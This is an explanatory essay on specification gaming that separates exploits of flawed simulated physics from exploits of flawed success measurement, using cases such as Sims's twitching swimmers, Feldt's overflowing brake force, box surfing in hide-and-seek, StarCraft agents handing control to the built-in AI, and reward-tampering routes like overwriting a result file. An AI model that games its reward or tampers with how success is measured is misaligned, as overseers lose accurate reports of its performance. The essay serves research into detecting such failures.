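# Exploiting simulated physics and exploiting the measurement of success: which carries over to the real world

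## The two kinds of exploit and how to tell them apart

Reinforcement learning and artificial evolution both produce behaviour by search. A programmer decides how to score an attempt, and a procedure called the optimizer tries many variations, builds on those that score well, and repeats. Sometimes the search finds behaviour that scores well without doing the task. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, uses its title phrase for any behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without achieving what its designer wanted.

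Such behaviour may exploit faulty physics or faulty measurement. Much of this training happens in simulated worlds, where a creature may, for instance, pick up speed from a rounding error. A measurement exploit might instead rely on a camera image that seems to show a robot holding an object that it is not holding. One would expect the first kind of exploit to stop working outside the simulator, because real physics has no rounding errors, and the second to keep working, because real cameras, tests and human judges also make mistakes.

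Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs are relevant to the real world, though they grant that the bugs can look irrelevant. They see a bug as a symptom of a designer's wrong assumption, and designers make wrong assumptions about real systems too. A traffic-routing network, for example, may have security holes that nobody thought of. Settling the question requires looking at cases, but first we need a way to work out how much of an inflated score comes from the physics and how much from the measurement.

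### A robot, a mug and a simulator

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a home robot that has to put a mug in the sink. The program that controls the robot is the agent. It receives observations, such as camera images, and issues actions, such as motor commands. Its policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that it uses to choose the next action. The arm, the mug, the counter and the sink are part of the environment. The environment's dynamics are the laws by which its present state and an action produce its next state. The reward is the number that training is meant to raise. It goes up when the mug gets closer to the sink and down when the mug breaks. In artificial evolution, the corresponding number is called fitness.

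Training on a physical robot is slow and hard on mugs, so engineers often train in a simulator, a program that approximates the real dynamics and the real sensors. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, go through the places where the approximation fails. Most simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid. They reduce the contact between fingers and mug to a few points or to idealised springs, which can produce forces that no real mug would exert. They rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and takes some of the motors' strength with it. The resulting difference between how a policy performs in simulation and how it performs on the real system is the reality gap. (Aljalbout and colleagues keep that term for the difference between the two environments, and call the difference in results the performance gap.)

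A reality gap is not by itself an exploit. *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) describes a hypothetical fleet of robots that open drawers in office kitchens. At one site the robots' pulls stall because the real drawer has a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated drawer lacks. The policy runs into the damper, but no search has targeted its absence from the simulation.

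Search changes this, because it selects for errors that happen to be favourable. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, give the effect a name, simulation optimization bias, and a formula. Let θ stand for the settings of a policy, J(θ) for its score averaged over all the physics it might meet, and Ĵ(θ) for its average score over a limited sample of simulators. Then

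E[max Ĵ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0.

The best score found in the sample is on average at least as high as the best score truly available. Suppose two policies are each worth 5, and the simulator's score for each is independently one point too high or one point too low, with equal chance. The higher of the two scores is 6 three times out of four and 4 otherwise, so it averages 5.5. With ten such policies, the highest score averages almost 6. Picking the winner inflates the score in the same way when the error is in how success is judged rather than in the simulated physics.

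### Two definitions and a test

A dynamics exploit is behaviour that scores well because the environment responds to actions in a way its designers did not intend. Suppose the highest-scoring policy is the one that presses the simulated fingers hardest against the mug's rim. The fingers sink a millimetre into the rim, and the program corrects the overlap with an enormous force that throws the mug into the sink.

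A measurement exploit is behaviour that scores well without achieving the intended outcome, because success is sensed, scored or reported wrongly. Suppose a robot is meant to put a mug in a sink, and success is judged from an overhead camera. If the robot learns to balance the mug on the tap, this counts as a success because the mug appears from above to be inside the sink.

To tell them apart, ask whether the intended outcome happened in the world where the agent was acting. The thrown mug really is in the simulated sink, and the score is a correct report about a world with bad physics. The mug on the tap is in no sink at all, simulated or otherwise. (Dharna and colleagues sort similar cases by whether the repair belongs in the reward or in the environment, and call the boundary fuzzy.)

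### Sensing, scoring and reporting

Measurement has three stages, and each can fail while the others work. Sensing observes what happened, scoring turns the observation into a number, and reporting passes the number to the optimizer or to a person. The overhead camera is a sensing failure, since no rule applied to its image could tell the tap from the basin below it. A scoring failure would be a rule that rewards any ceramic in the sink, including the pieces of a mug the robot dropped there. *Physical AI* gives a more realistic example, in which a rule credits a robot for inserting a part to the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. Reporting fails if the robot's software can overwrite the file that holds the result.

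Research on reward tampering supports this division. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) discusses rewards that come from a reward model, a trained network that judges how well a task went and replaces a hand-written rule. It lists the parts of the process an agent might interfere with: the human feedback that trains the model, the observation the model scores, the code that runs it, and the machine register that holds the resulting number. The observation belongs to sensing, the feedback and the code belong to scoring, and the register belongs to reporting. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes a coarser distinction between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs. The repair depends on the stage. A second camera helps with the tap but not with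 the overwritten file, which needs protected software.

Sensing and scoring are harder to separate in reward models, because one network takes in pictures and puts out a number. If a careful person could have judged correctly from the same pictures, the fault is in the scoring. *RoboReward* (2026) describes errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robotics, on recordings of real robots. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a run that ended with a toy monkey still hanging above the towel where it belonged, and 2 out of 5 to a run in which the robot did pull a drawer open. A person looking at the frames can easily catch both mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) starts from the premise that no real-world reward function is perfect, and these errors on real camera images of physical robots support it.

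### Splitting an inflated score

Some bookkeeping makes the expected difference in transfer exact. It comes from no published framework and involves only adding and subtracting one quantity. Fix a policy after training, and let J(P, m) be its average result under dynamics P according to measure m. Write P′ for the simulated dynamics and P for the real ones, m′ for the measure in use and u for the true outcome, in the same units. The score that came out of training is J(P′, m′). What the policy really achieves in the world is J(P, u). The difference between them is the total overstatement, and it splits in two:

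J(P′, m′) − J(P, u) = [J(P′, m′) − J(P, m′)] + [J(P, m′) − J(P, u)]

The first bracket, the dynamics term, is the change in score when real physics replaces simulated physics and the measure stays the same. The policy loses this part of its score on transfer. The second bracket, the measurement term, is how much the measure overstates the true outcome in the real world. This overstatement remains after transfer.

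Two hypothetical robots show how much the terms can vary from case to case. A walking robot covers 10 metres per trial in simulation by exploiting the simulated ground contact. On hardware, its distance sensor reads 3 metres, which is the distance it actually covers. A grasping hand, judged by camera, succeeds in 90% of simulated trials and 85% of real ones, but it actually holds the object in only 5% of the real trials.

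| | Walking robot | Grasping hand |
|---|---|---|
| Score in simulation, J(P′, m′) | 10 m | 90% |
| Score on hardware, J(P, m′) | 3 m | 85% |
| True result on hardware, J(P, u) | 3 m | 5% |
| Total overstatement | 7 m | 85 points |
| Dynamics term | 7 m | 5 points |
| Measurement term | 0 m | 80 points |

The operator of each robot sees only the top two rows. The walker's reading drops from 10 in simulation to 3 on hardware, which would make anyone stop and investigate. The hand's reading drops only from 90 to 85, which looks like good engineering, so the operator sees no reason not to ship it, even though it almost never grasps anything.

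Standard definitions do not help the second operator. Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap as the absolute difference between a policy's expected reward in simulation and in reality, using the same reward function for both. This measures only the size of the dynamics term. They say a small gap ensures effective transfer, which is true if the reward tracks the task. The useless hand has a gap of five points, so their formula would count it as transferring very well.

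Published experiments show the same pattern. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot policy was trained on an assembly task with a nut, using only the reward from a vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text), although the environment also supplied the true reward. The model's reward climbed during training, but the policy never completed the task. The researchers could see this because they plotted the true reward next to the predicted one; the predicted curve alone would have looked like learning. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, describe the same problem in policies trained on the judgements of strong general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro. They distinguish "perceived success" from "true success", their terms for J(P, m′) and J(P, u). The error can also carry over to a physical robot. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*,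 trained policies in simulation against a visual reward model and found that the policies learned to open the wrong drawer, and did so again on a physical arm.

### The transfer test

A transfer test takes a policy from one environment, runs it in the environment that the first one represents, and compares the scores and true outcomes in the two. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) ran an exemplary test with a small wheeled robot in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a lab room in three layouts, scanned each layout in 3D and loaded the scans into Habitat, a navigation simulator. Nine policies then drove the same routes in the room and in the simulator, for a total of 810 runs, including about 40 hours on the real robot. The task definition and scoring formula were the same in both.

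Almost every policy reached its goal nearly every time in simulation. On the robot, success rates varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. Much of the mismatch came from a dynamics exploit. In Habitat, an agent that hit an obstacle slid along it, and the policies had learned to take shortcuts by sliding. The real robot has bump sensors that stop it on contact. When Kadian and colleagues switched sliding off in the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.844.

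They write that policies of this sort fail "disastrously" in the real world, but their own averages show a clear loss that is well short of collapse. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines success with the shortness of the path, the three policies trained with sliding scored 0.70, 0.80 and 0.80 in the simulated room and 0.64, 0.58 and 0.61 in the real one. One policy trained without sliding scored higher on the robot than in simulation, 0.53 against 0.37, so the dynamics term can be negative. The measurement term can be negative too, as the open drawer's 2 out of 5 shows, and a negative term can hide a positive one in the total.

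Kadian and colleagues also checked their measuring instrument. A run counted as a success if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal, with its position taken from a laser scanner. In 45 trials they compared the scanner's readings with a tape measure and found an average error of about 7 centimetres. This check puts a limit on the measurement term, but a team could easily skip it.

It is easy to leave out because engineers tend to treat the real trial as the truth. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) calls reality the "slow but accurate" evaluation and simulation the "fast but partially accurate" one. That is right about physics, but the grasping hand's 85% also came from real trials. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) poses the modern version of the problem, which is to use costly real trials and cheap simulated ones to estimate the average of a scoring function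 over real trials of a fixed policy. That average is J(P, m′). Better statistics reduce the number of real trials needed to estimate it; *Physical AI* reports that one method, SureSim, needs 20 to 25% fewer for the same precision. Applied to the hand, such methods would estimate the same 85% more precisely.

*Physical AI* gives a separate check for each kind of fault. To find errors in the dynamics, engineers replay identical commands in simulation and on hardware and compare the responses. To find cases where simulated success is not real success, they check the success rule against physical outcomes. Many projects do neither. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), most results for robotics agents that write code come from simulation alone, without paired real trials, so even the dynamics error is unknown for those systems.

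### Two limits of the split

Some exploits need flaws in both the physics and the measurement, so how much of the gain is attributed to each depends on which flaw is removed first. Sliding in Habitat is partly such a case. When an agent slid around an obstacle, Habitat measured the step as the straight line between its start and end points, even if that line ran through a wall, so the path looked shorter than it was. Removing either flaw fixes the undercount, because an agent that can't slide takes no such detour, and measuring the actual path would count the full distance it slid.

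Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut like this raises a policy's score from 4 to 10, and that fixing either the physics or the measure brings it back to 4. The formula above changes the physics first, so it attributes all 6 points to the dynamics, whereas correcting the measure first would attribute them all to the measurement. Shapley values, a method from game theory that *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applies to changes in a model's performance, average over the possible orders and would give 3 points to each. That divides the blame fairly but doesn't predict what happens on hardware, where the score falls by the full 6 points because deployment replaces the physics and keeps the measure. Questions of transfer therefore call for changing the physics first, and an exploit that depends on both flaws behaves like a dynamics exploit.

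The other limit concerns the words "keeps the measure". A measurement exploit carries its score over only if the deployed measure shares the flaw, and often the measures differ. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulated rewards may use privileged data, such as exact collisions, that a real robot cannot obtain. Suppose the grasping hand trains against a simulated camera, but the real workshop weighs what the hand lifts, and the score drops from 90% to 5%. To the operator this looks like the walker's failure, so the team may spend months improving the simulated physics of fingers. The team can avoid this mistake by changing one thing at a time, first running the real hand with the old camera measure, which would give 85%, and only then switching to the scale.

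Conversely, a real measure can have flaws that its simulated counterpart lacked. Krakovna and colleagues note that designers usually assume the agent's actions cannot affect the task specification. This holds for an agent confined to a simulator, but in the real world the specification is physically stored in a computer's memory or a person's head, where an agent may be able to affect it. Changing how the workshop measures success also doesn't change how the hand behaves. A scale on the bench lets the operator discover that the hand fails to grasp in 95% of trials, but it doesn't reduce the failures.

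## Evolved creatures that gained energy from calculation errors

The best-known dynamics exploits date from the early 1990s, when the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims bred animals made of blocks inside a simulated world. Some of them swam or jumped using energy from errors in the program's arithmetic rather than from their muscles.

*Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) describes a program that tests a population of several hundred simulated creatures on a task, such as swimming. The most successful survive, and the program makes the next generation by copying, combining and randomly mutating their virtual genes, which are coded instructions for growing a body. Each creature consists of rigid blocks connected by joints, and a small network of artificial neurons drives the joints. Body and network evolve together, so the search can change the number and size of the blocks as well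 as how they move.

Sims measured a swimmer's fitness by its speed, calculated from the distance its centre of mass had travelled from the start. He gave more weight to the last part of the trial so that a single push at the beginning would not win. He simulated water by removing gravity and applying a drag force to every moving surface. The land simulation had gravity, friction and a floor, and fitness there was horizontal speed, which tall creatures could at first get by falling over. A jumper's fitness was the greatest height that its lowest part reached.

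*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from the researchers involved, including one about Sims's simulator. The simulator at first used Euler's method, the simplest way to compute motion step by step. This worked well for ordinary movement, but errors could build up in fast movement. Creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

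### How a fast twitch creates energy

A computer simulates motion by calculating positions and velocities at separate moments, a short time h apart. Euler's method assumes that velocity and force stay constant from one moment to the next. Both change continuously as a limb swings, so each step ends slightly off the true path.

A weight on a spring shows what the error does to energy. This is a textbook illustration and not Sims's own equations. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting point, v its velocity, and w its angular frequency, which says how fast it swings (w = 20 is about three swings a second). The spring accelerates the weight by −w²x, so one Euler step gives

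new x = x + hv

new v = v − hw²x

The energy, per unit of mass, is E = ½(v² + w²x²). Putting the new values into this formula produces two terms in xv that cancel, and what remains is

new E = (1 + w²h²)E.

A real spring without friction would keep E constant, but the simulated one gains energy at every step because the bracket is always greater than 1. On a graph with wx along one axis and v along the other, the true motion follows a circle. Each Euler step moves along a tangent to the circle, so it always ends outside it.

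With h = 0.01 seconds, a simulated second takes 100 steps. Over those steps, the energy grows by a factor of about 1.01 at w = 1, which nobody would notice, and about 50 at w = 20.

A swimmer gains energy only if the calculation error adds more than the water's drag removes. If drag slows the weight at a rate of c times its velocity, the energy changes by a factor of about 1 − ch + w²h² per step, averaged over a swing. The table shows the energy left after one second, with a starting energy of 1 and c = 1.

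| Angular frequency w | Euler, no drag | Euler, with drag | Real spring, with drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 50.5 | 19.2 | 0.37 |

The simulation is almost exact for slow movement, which fits the report that the method worked well for typical motion. At w = 10 the error cancels the drag, and above that the water seems to add energy to the swimmer. A creature that twitches a little faster than its relatives therefore swims a little faster and leaves more offspring, and after enough generations the whole population moves by twitching.

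The size of the parts probably mattered too. In Sims's creatures, muscle strength grew with a block's cross-section, and mass grew with its volume. Halving a block's length, width and height left it with a quarter of the strength and an eighth of the mass, so its muscle could shake it faster.

The jumpers exploited a different fault. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its parts together in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw it into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare the results to "impossibly-strong grasshoppers".

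Neither trick would work with a real body. A real fin has only the energy that its muscle supplies, and it loses that energy to the water, so a twitching swimmer would hardly move. An animal that tried to jump by knocking its corners together would stay on the ground, because colliding parts of one body push on each other with equal and opposite forces, which cannot lift the body's centre of mass.

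The swimmers and the jumpers both exploited the simulated physics rather than the measurement of success, because the measurements were accurate. The swimmers did cross the simulated water, and the jumpers did leave the simulated floor.

### Soft robots that made their own physics coarser

Lehman and colleagues also describe later work by Nick Cheney and colleagues, who evolved soft robots made of small cells. Sims's swimmers had exploited a time step set by someone else, but these robots' bodies helped determine theirs. To save computing time, the simulator used a rule of thumb that treated bodies with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter time steps, so bodies with few cells got long ones.

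Evolution produced robots of only a few cells. During a long time step, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected the contact and pushed them out with a strong upward force. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

A longer time step can let a simulated creature gain more energy from the ground. Suppose a cell in its body is moving down at 1 metre per second. It sinks at most 1 millimetre into the ground between checks if the program checks for contact every thousandth of a second, and up to 10 millimetres if it checks every hundredth. If the ground pushes back like a spring, the energy it releases grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step can supply a hundred times as much. A real floor resists from the first touch, taking energy from the foot as it slows, and can return no more than it took. The simulated cell reaches its full depth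 without slowing down, so the push that follows adds energy that the ground never took from it.

A real soft robot that lost most of its cells would be smaller, but the floor would be the same, and the robot would still have to crawl with its own muscles.

### An aircraft brake that pulled too hard to register

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software researcher in Sweden, used artificial evolution to write programs that stop landing aircraft. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes the system. An aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a program updates the brake pressure on the drums for every 10 metres of cable that runs out. A simulator calculated the aircraft's position, velocity and deceleration, and the forces in the system, every 62.5 milliseconds.

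Evolution favoured programs with lower total penalties, and zero was a perfect score. A program received penalties if the aircraft ran past 335 metres, the force in the cable exceeded 360 kilonewtons, the pilot felt more than 2.8 times the force of gravity, or the pull on the hook exceeded what the airframe could withstand.

Feldt expected a long search, but according to Lehman and colleagues, almost perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Feldt could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulated physics. The programs were braking so hard that the force became too large for the computer to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero, like an old car's odometer. The simulation therefore registered no strain on the cable, hook or pilot, and gave the programs a perfect score. On a real runway, the same command could snap the cable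 or tear the aircraft apart.

This was an exploit of the simulated physics, although it looks like a measurement exploit because the score recorded no stress when the program had ordered an enormous pull. A simulated cable's only stress is the number the simulator calculates for it. That number was zero because the simulator's law of force turned a very hard pull into no pull at all, so the penalties correctly reflected the stress on the cable.

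Replacing the simulated physics with real physics gives the same answer. If the braking is real and the penalty rules are unchanged, a working force gauge on the cable registers the full pull and the score collapses, so the loss is attributed to the dynamics term.

Whether this exploited the simulated physics or the measurement depends on where the overflow happened. If the simulator had slowed the aircraft with the correct, enormous force, and only a copy of the number kept for scoring had rolled over to zero, the simulated pilot would have suffered the full force while the recorded force was zero. That would be a sensing failure, and it could also occur on a real runway if the electronics of a real gauge rolled over in the same way.

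The anecdote places the error in the force calculation at the moment the hook catches the cable, which supports the first reading. But an aircraft with no force on it does not stop, and a program that let it run on would have received a heavy penalty. Lehman and colleagues write that the calculated force was zero only "sometimes", so perhaps the programs stopped the aircraft in the other steps.

### Repairs

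Sims fixed the physics without changing the goal. The version of the simulator he described in 1994 used Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg, a more accurate method that estimates its own error at each step and shortens the step when the error is too large. Even with a fixed step of 0.01 seconds, this method would change the energy of the spring with w = 20 and no drag by less than one part in ten thousand over a second, whereas Euler's method multiplies it by 50. The new simulator also shortened the step whenever two bodies overlapped too far. Lehman and colleagues report that after these repairs, the creatures evolved many other ways of moving that broke no physical law.

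Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, adjusted the calculation of the time step, and raised the minimum size of a creature. The last change only rules out the bodies that had benefited from the error, without correcting the physics.

Feldt's published results look like they came from a simulator that worked correctly. Feldt reports that the best of 80 evolved programs failed 392 of 10,000 test landings and the worst failed 3,609. Feldt (2002), in *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, concludes that the task was too hard for the evolutionary algorithm. Feldt had probably fixed the overflow by then, and if so, the fix also removed the near-perfect scores.

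Hidden errors of this kind can mislead engineers as well as optimizers. Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, tested 400 evolved programs, found that none broke the limit on cable force, and suggested that a weaker and possibly cheaper cable might do. A force that rolled over to zero would also stay within the limit. That probably wasn't the reason here, since many programs broke the limits for the hook and the pilot, so the simulator was registering large forces. Engineers should still check the simulated cable force before buying a weaker cable. The 1998 paper calls the evaluation environment "a single point of failure", because every evolved program depends on it.

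Fixing one fault in a simulation sometimes reveals another. Lehman and colleagues describe how William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' model of the forces allowed. The physicists patched the model, but the next result violated another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

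### What the stories are worth as evidence

None of these stories includes a test on hardware, so the behavior of a real body can only be inferred from physics. That inference is safe where the trick creates energy or momentum from nothing, but it doesn't show how much performance would be lost. Researchers have measured that loss in other systems, including a walking robot that they tested outside its simulator.

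The collection is fairly good evidence that the exploits happened. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, took them from the people who had done the experiments, and made those people co-authors. Sims's case also has support from the time. Sims warned in print in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaked energy, even rounding errors, and links to "Virtual Creature Bloopers", a video of outtakes in which creatures found unexpected ways to cheat.

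The anecdote's details are less reliable. In it, Feldt's aircraft land on a carrier, but in the 1998 and 1999 papers they land on a runway. Its title gives floating-point overflow as the cause, but in standard floating-point arithmetic a number that is too large becomes infinity. Rolling over to zero is typical of whole numbers stored in a fixed number of digits. Neither slip casts much doubt on the main story, but the account of where the overflow happened relies on the same recollection.

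The collection gives little evidence of how common such exploits are. Lehman and colleagues chose their "greatest hits" from 90 submissions, and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. They still conclude that surprises of this sort are common, and they suggest surveying researchers next. The published literature can't settle the question either because, as they point out, papers usually report only the final, successful experiments, and researchers tend to see a bug as a nuisance rather than a result.

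Independent replication would help, but Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, found it remarkable how little work had by then replicated or extended Sims's results. Cheney's robots and the video game NERO at least show that the problem was not limited to one program. In NERO, simulated robots evolved a wiggle that carried them up vertical walls because of a little-known bug in the game engine, which NERO's developers had not written.

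Choosing exploits that make good stories also favours the ones anyone can see. People notice a creature that shoots into the air without pushing off, and they retell the story for decades. A swimmer that gained 5% of its speed from an integration error would have looked like a good swimmer, and nobody would have sent in a story about it. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly, which would catch the jumper but probably not the swimmer. To catch the swimmer, someone would have to compare the energy its muscles supplied with the work it did against the water.

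## Hide-and-seek agents and a tic-tac-toe program: when the flawed environment is the real one

Sims's twitching swimmers would fail in real water because the simulated water only approximated it. But an agent built for a video game or a tournament between programs has to perform in the environment it trains in, so a flaw that helps it in training is still there afterwards.

### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

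In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek against each other. One to three hiders face one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. An agent can push itself around, grab a nearby object, and lock an object in place so that only its own team can unlock it.

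A game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 96. At each later step, the hiders receive a reward of 1 if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers receive the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square loses 10 points. Agents receive no reward for using boxes or ramps.

The agents learned by playing against each other, so each team's progress made the game harder for the other. Six strategies appeared in turn. The game counts below are approximate and come from Baker and colleagues, except the last, which comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

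| Strategy | Team | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building forts out of locked boxes | Hiders | 25 million |
| Climbing into the forts with ramps | Seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the arena | Hiders | 110 million |
| Riding on boxes | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes as well | Hiders | 458 million |

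Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to end the contest, because the seekers seemed to have no tool left. But the seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box across the arena to the hiders' fort. The researchers called this box surfing.

Surfing works because the simulation simplifies how agents move. A real runner moves forward by pushing back against the floor. The simulated agents have no legs, so the designers let them apply a force directly to themselves, which looks like running as long as they are on the floor. They can apply the same force while they are on top of a box, and an agent that grabs the box beneath it carries the box along. A person who tried this would pull the box forward with their hands and push it back just as hard with their feet, so apart from a few jolts it would stay where it was.

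The mistake here was in the designers' description of an agent, not in the step-by-step calculation, where the errors that propelled Sims's swimmers arose. The simulator correctly calculated what a self-propelled agent does to a box it is holding, and a more accurate method would produce the same ride.

Other tricks did exploit how the simulator handled contact between objects. Dharna and colleagues describe hiders pushing a ramp into a corner of the arena at an angle that forced it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Packt Hub's *Open AI researchers advance multi-agent competition by training AI agents* reports that seekers found they could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Quanta Magazine had written that the simulator prevented physical impossibilities such as agents walking through walls, but ramps could evidently still pass through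 them.

All of these are dynamics exploits, because the score was correct each time. A seeker that surfed to a fort did see the hiders, and hiders that got rid of the ramps did stay out of sight. Physical robots could not copy any of these exploits.

The evidence for surfing is better than the evidence for Sims's jumpers. Baker and colleagues plotted three independent training runs, published the code for the arena, and saw all six strategies again when they fixed the size of the teams and the number and shape of the boxes. They also found that hiders could stop the surfing by locking the boxes early, without anyone repairing the physics, although teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Someone who watched only late games between larger teams might see no surfing and conclude that the arena didn't have the flaw.

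Agents can surprise researchers without exploiting a flaw. In a variant of hide-and-seek, hiders had to protect food pellets from the seekers, and Baker and colleagues hoped they would build a large fort around them. The hiders instead pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, and walled them in with boxes. The researchers found this "completely surprising", but the simulated boxes and bodies behaved as designed, and the same plan would work with real ones.

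### Running away for ever

An earlier trick did not rely on strange physics. In the first versions of the game the ground had no edge, and Dharna and colleagues report that hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards with it for ever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. With their head start, they always won. Packt Hub adds that hiders learned to run endlessly only in rare cases.

The designers responded by walling in the playing area and adding the penalty for leaving it. The walls seem to have mattered, because when Baker and colleagues later trained single hiders without walls, some again ran away behind boxes.

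Dharna and colleagues class the trick as an exploit of the environment because the repair changed both the environment and the reward, though they say it would have fitted equally well among exploits of faulty rewards. But the way an exploit is repaired doesn't reliably show what kind of exploit it was. Either a high enough wall or a large enough penalty could have stopped the running, and the engineers' choice between them doesn't change what the hiders did.

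Whether the hiders exploited the physics or the measurement depends on the outcome the designers wanted. If they wanted the hiders to stay out of sight, the hiders did so and the score was correct, though the endless ground was unexpected. If they wanted the hiders to stay out of sight within an arena, the scoring rule left out a condition, and the trick was a measurement exploit. The designers can settle this by writing down the goal, before anyone repairs anything.

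Endless running also shows that an exploit of a simulator's dynamics may work outside the simulator. A robot with a head start and a large board could do the same on a real open field. The strategy would fail in a walled yard, whether real or simulated.

### A move that crashed the opponents

Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 tournament that was the final project in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin. The students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe against each other on an infinitely large board. Most programs searched through possible moves, but one was a neural network that its makers evolved using a method first applied to the board game Othello.

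The network took the board position as input and gave the coordinates of its next move as output. Its output units raised the number e (about 2.718) to the power of the signal they received, which let them cover a wide range of coordinates. A signal of 5 produces a coordinate of about 148, while a signal of 15 produces one of about 3.3 million. A small change in the network could therefore place a move extremely far away.

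The program evolved to open with a move of this kind because doing so won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. If an opponent stored the board as a full grid with one byte per square, a move a million squares across and a million up would require a trillion bytes, far more than a student's computer had in 1997. A program that stored only the occupied squares would have needed just one more entry.

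Like box surfing, this was a dynamics exploit, because the other programs were part of the network's environment and responded to a move in a way that the students who wrote them had not intended. But these programs were the actual opponents in the tournament, so the exploit crashed them without having to transfer from a simulator. Someone would have had to rewrite the opponents or change the rules to stop it.

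The story comes from a single recollection without match records, so it can't show how often the trick worked. But one crashed opponent is enough to show that this kind of flaw can exist in the environment where a program is used.

### Agents that let the game fight for them

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) turned battles from StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game in which players command armies, into a benchmark for comparing learning algorithms. A separate agent controls each soldier on one side and sees only what is near that soldier. The game's built-in AI, a set of hand-written rules, controls the enemy army. Under one version of the reward, the agents receive 1 for winning a battle and −1 for losing it, so they cannot farm points from regenerating shields, as other agents did in the same benchmark.

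Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues about the first experiments that rewarded only the result. The rewards went up, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area where the training software controlled them. The software then handed the soldiers back to StarCraft's built-in AI, which was good enough to win.

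The team changed the software so that the built-in AI could not take over. StarCraft soldiers normally return fire without orders, and in the published benchmark Samvelyan and colleagues also switched this off for the learning side, so that the agents would have to discover tactics themselves.

Dharna and colleagues say they would have classed this as a reward problem if the team had penalised the hand-over instead, which again classifies the flaw by its repair. The team's goal is a clearer basis for classifying it. The reward correctly recorded that the army had won, but Foerster's team wanted the agents to win the battle themselves, and the agents had left the fighting to someone else's program. The exploit therefore needed both a boundary that handed over control and a score that didn't depend on who was in control, so fixing either flaw would have made it useless.

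Similar hand-overs could happen in physical systems. Suppose a delivery robot calls a remote human driver whenever it leaves its mapped area, and its reward counts the parcels that arrive. It could earn a high score by leaving the area immediately and letting the human deliver the parcels. This exploit would be much like that of the StarCraft agents, and real physics would not prevent it.

### When a dynamics exploit vanishes

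A dynamics exploit fails to carry over only when its environment simulates another system that lacks the flaw. The term describes how the exploit works, but whether the exploit carries over also depends on where the policy will be used.

The bookkeeping from the beginning applies here, with P′ as the training environment and P as the place of use. If the five-in-a-row network evolved against the same programs it met in the tournament, P′ and P were identical and the dynamics term is zero. If its makers only wanted to win matches, the measurement term is also zero, and the score was not inflated. If they wanted it to play five-in-a-row well, the wins by forfeit overstated its skill, and all of that overstatement belongs to the measurement term, because the tournament counted an opponent's crash as a win.

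The answer depends on the opponents. If the network had faced a new class whose programs stored only occupied squares, its distant opening move would have wasted a turn. P′ and P would then differ, and the lost wins would appear in the dynamics term, as would happen with a swimmer put in real water.

Games show why the intended use matters. NERO's wall-climbing robots exploited a bug in the game's own engine. The developers planned to release that game, so without a fix, players would have encountered the same robots. Box surfing would likewise keep working in a hide-and-seek video game, but it would be a useless skill for a physical robot to learn in simulation.

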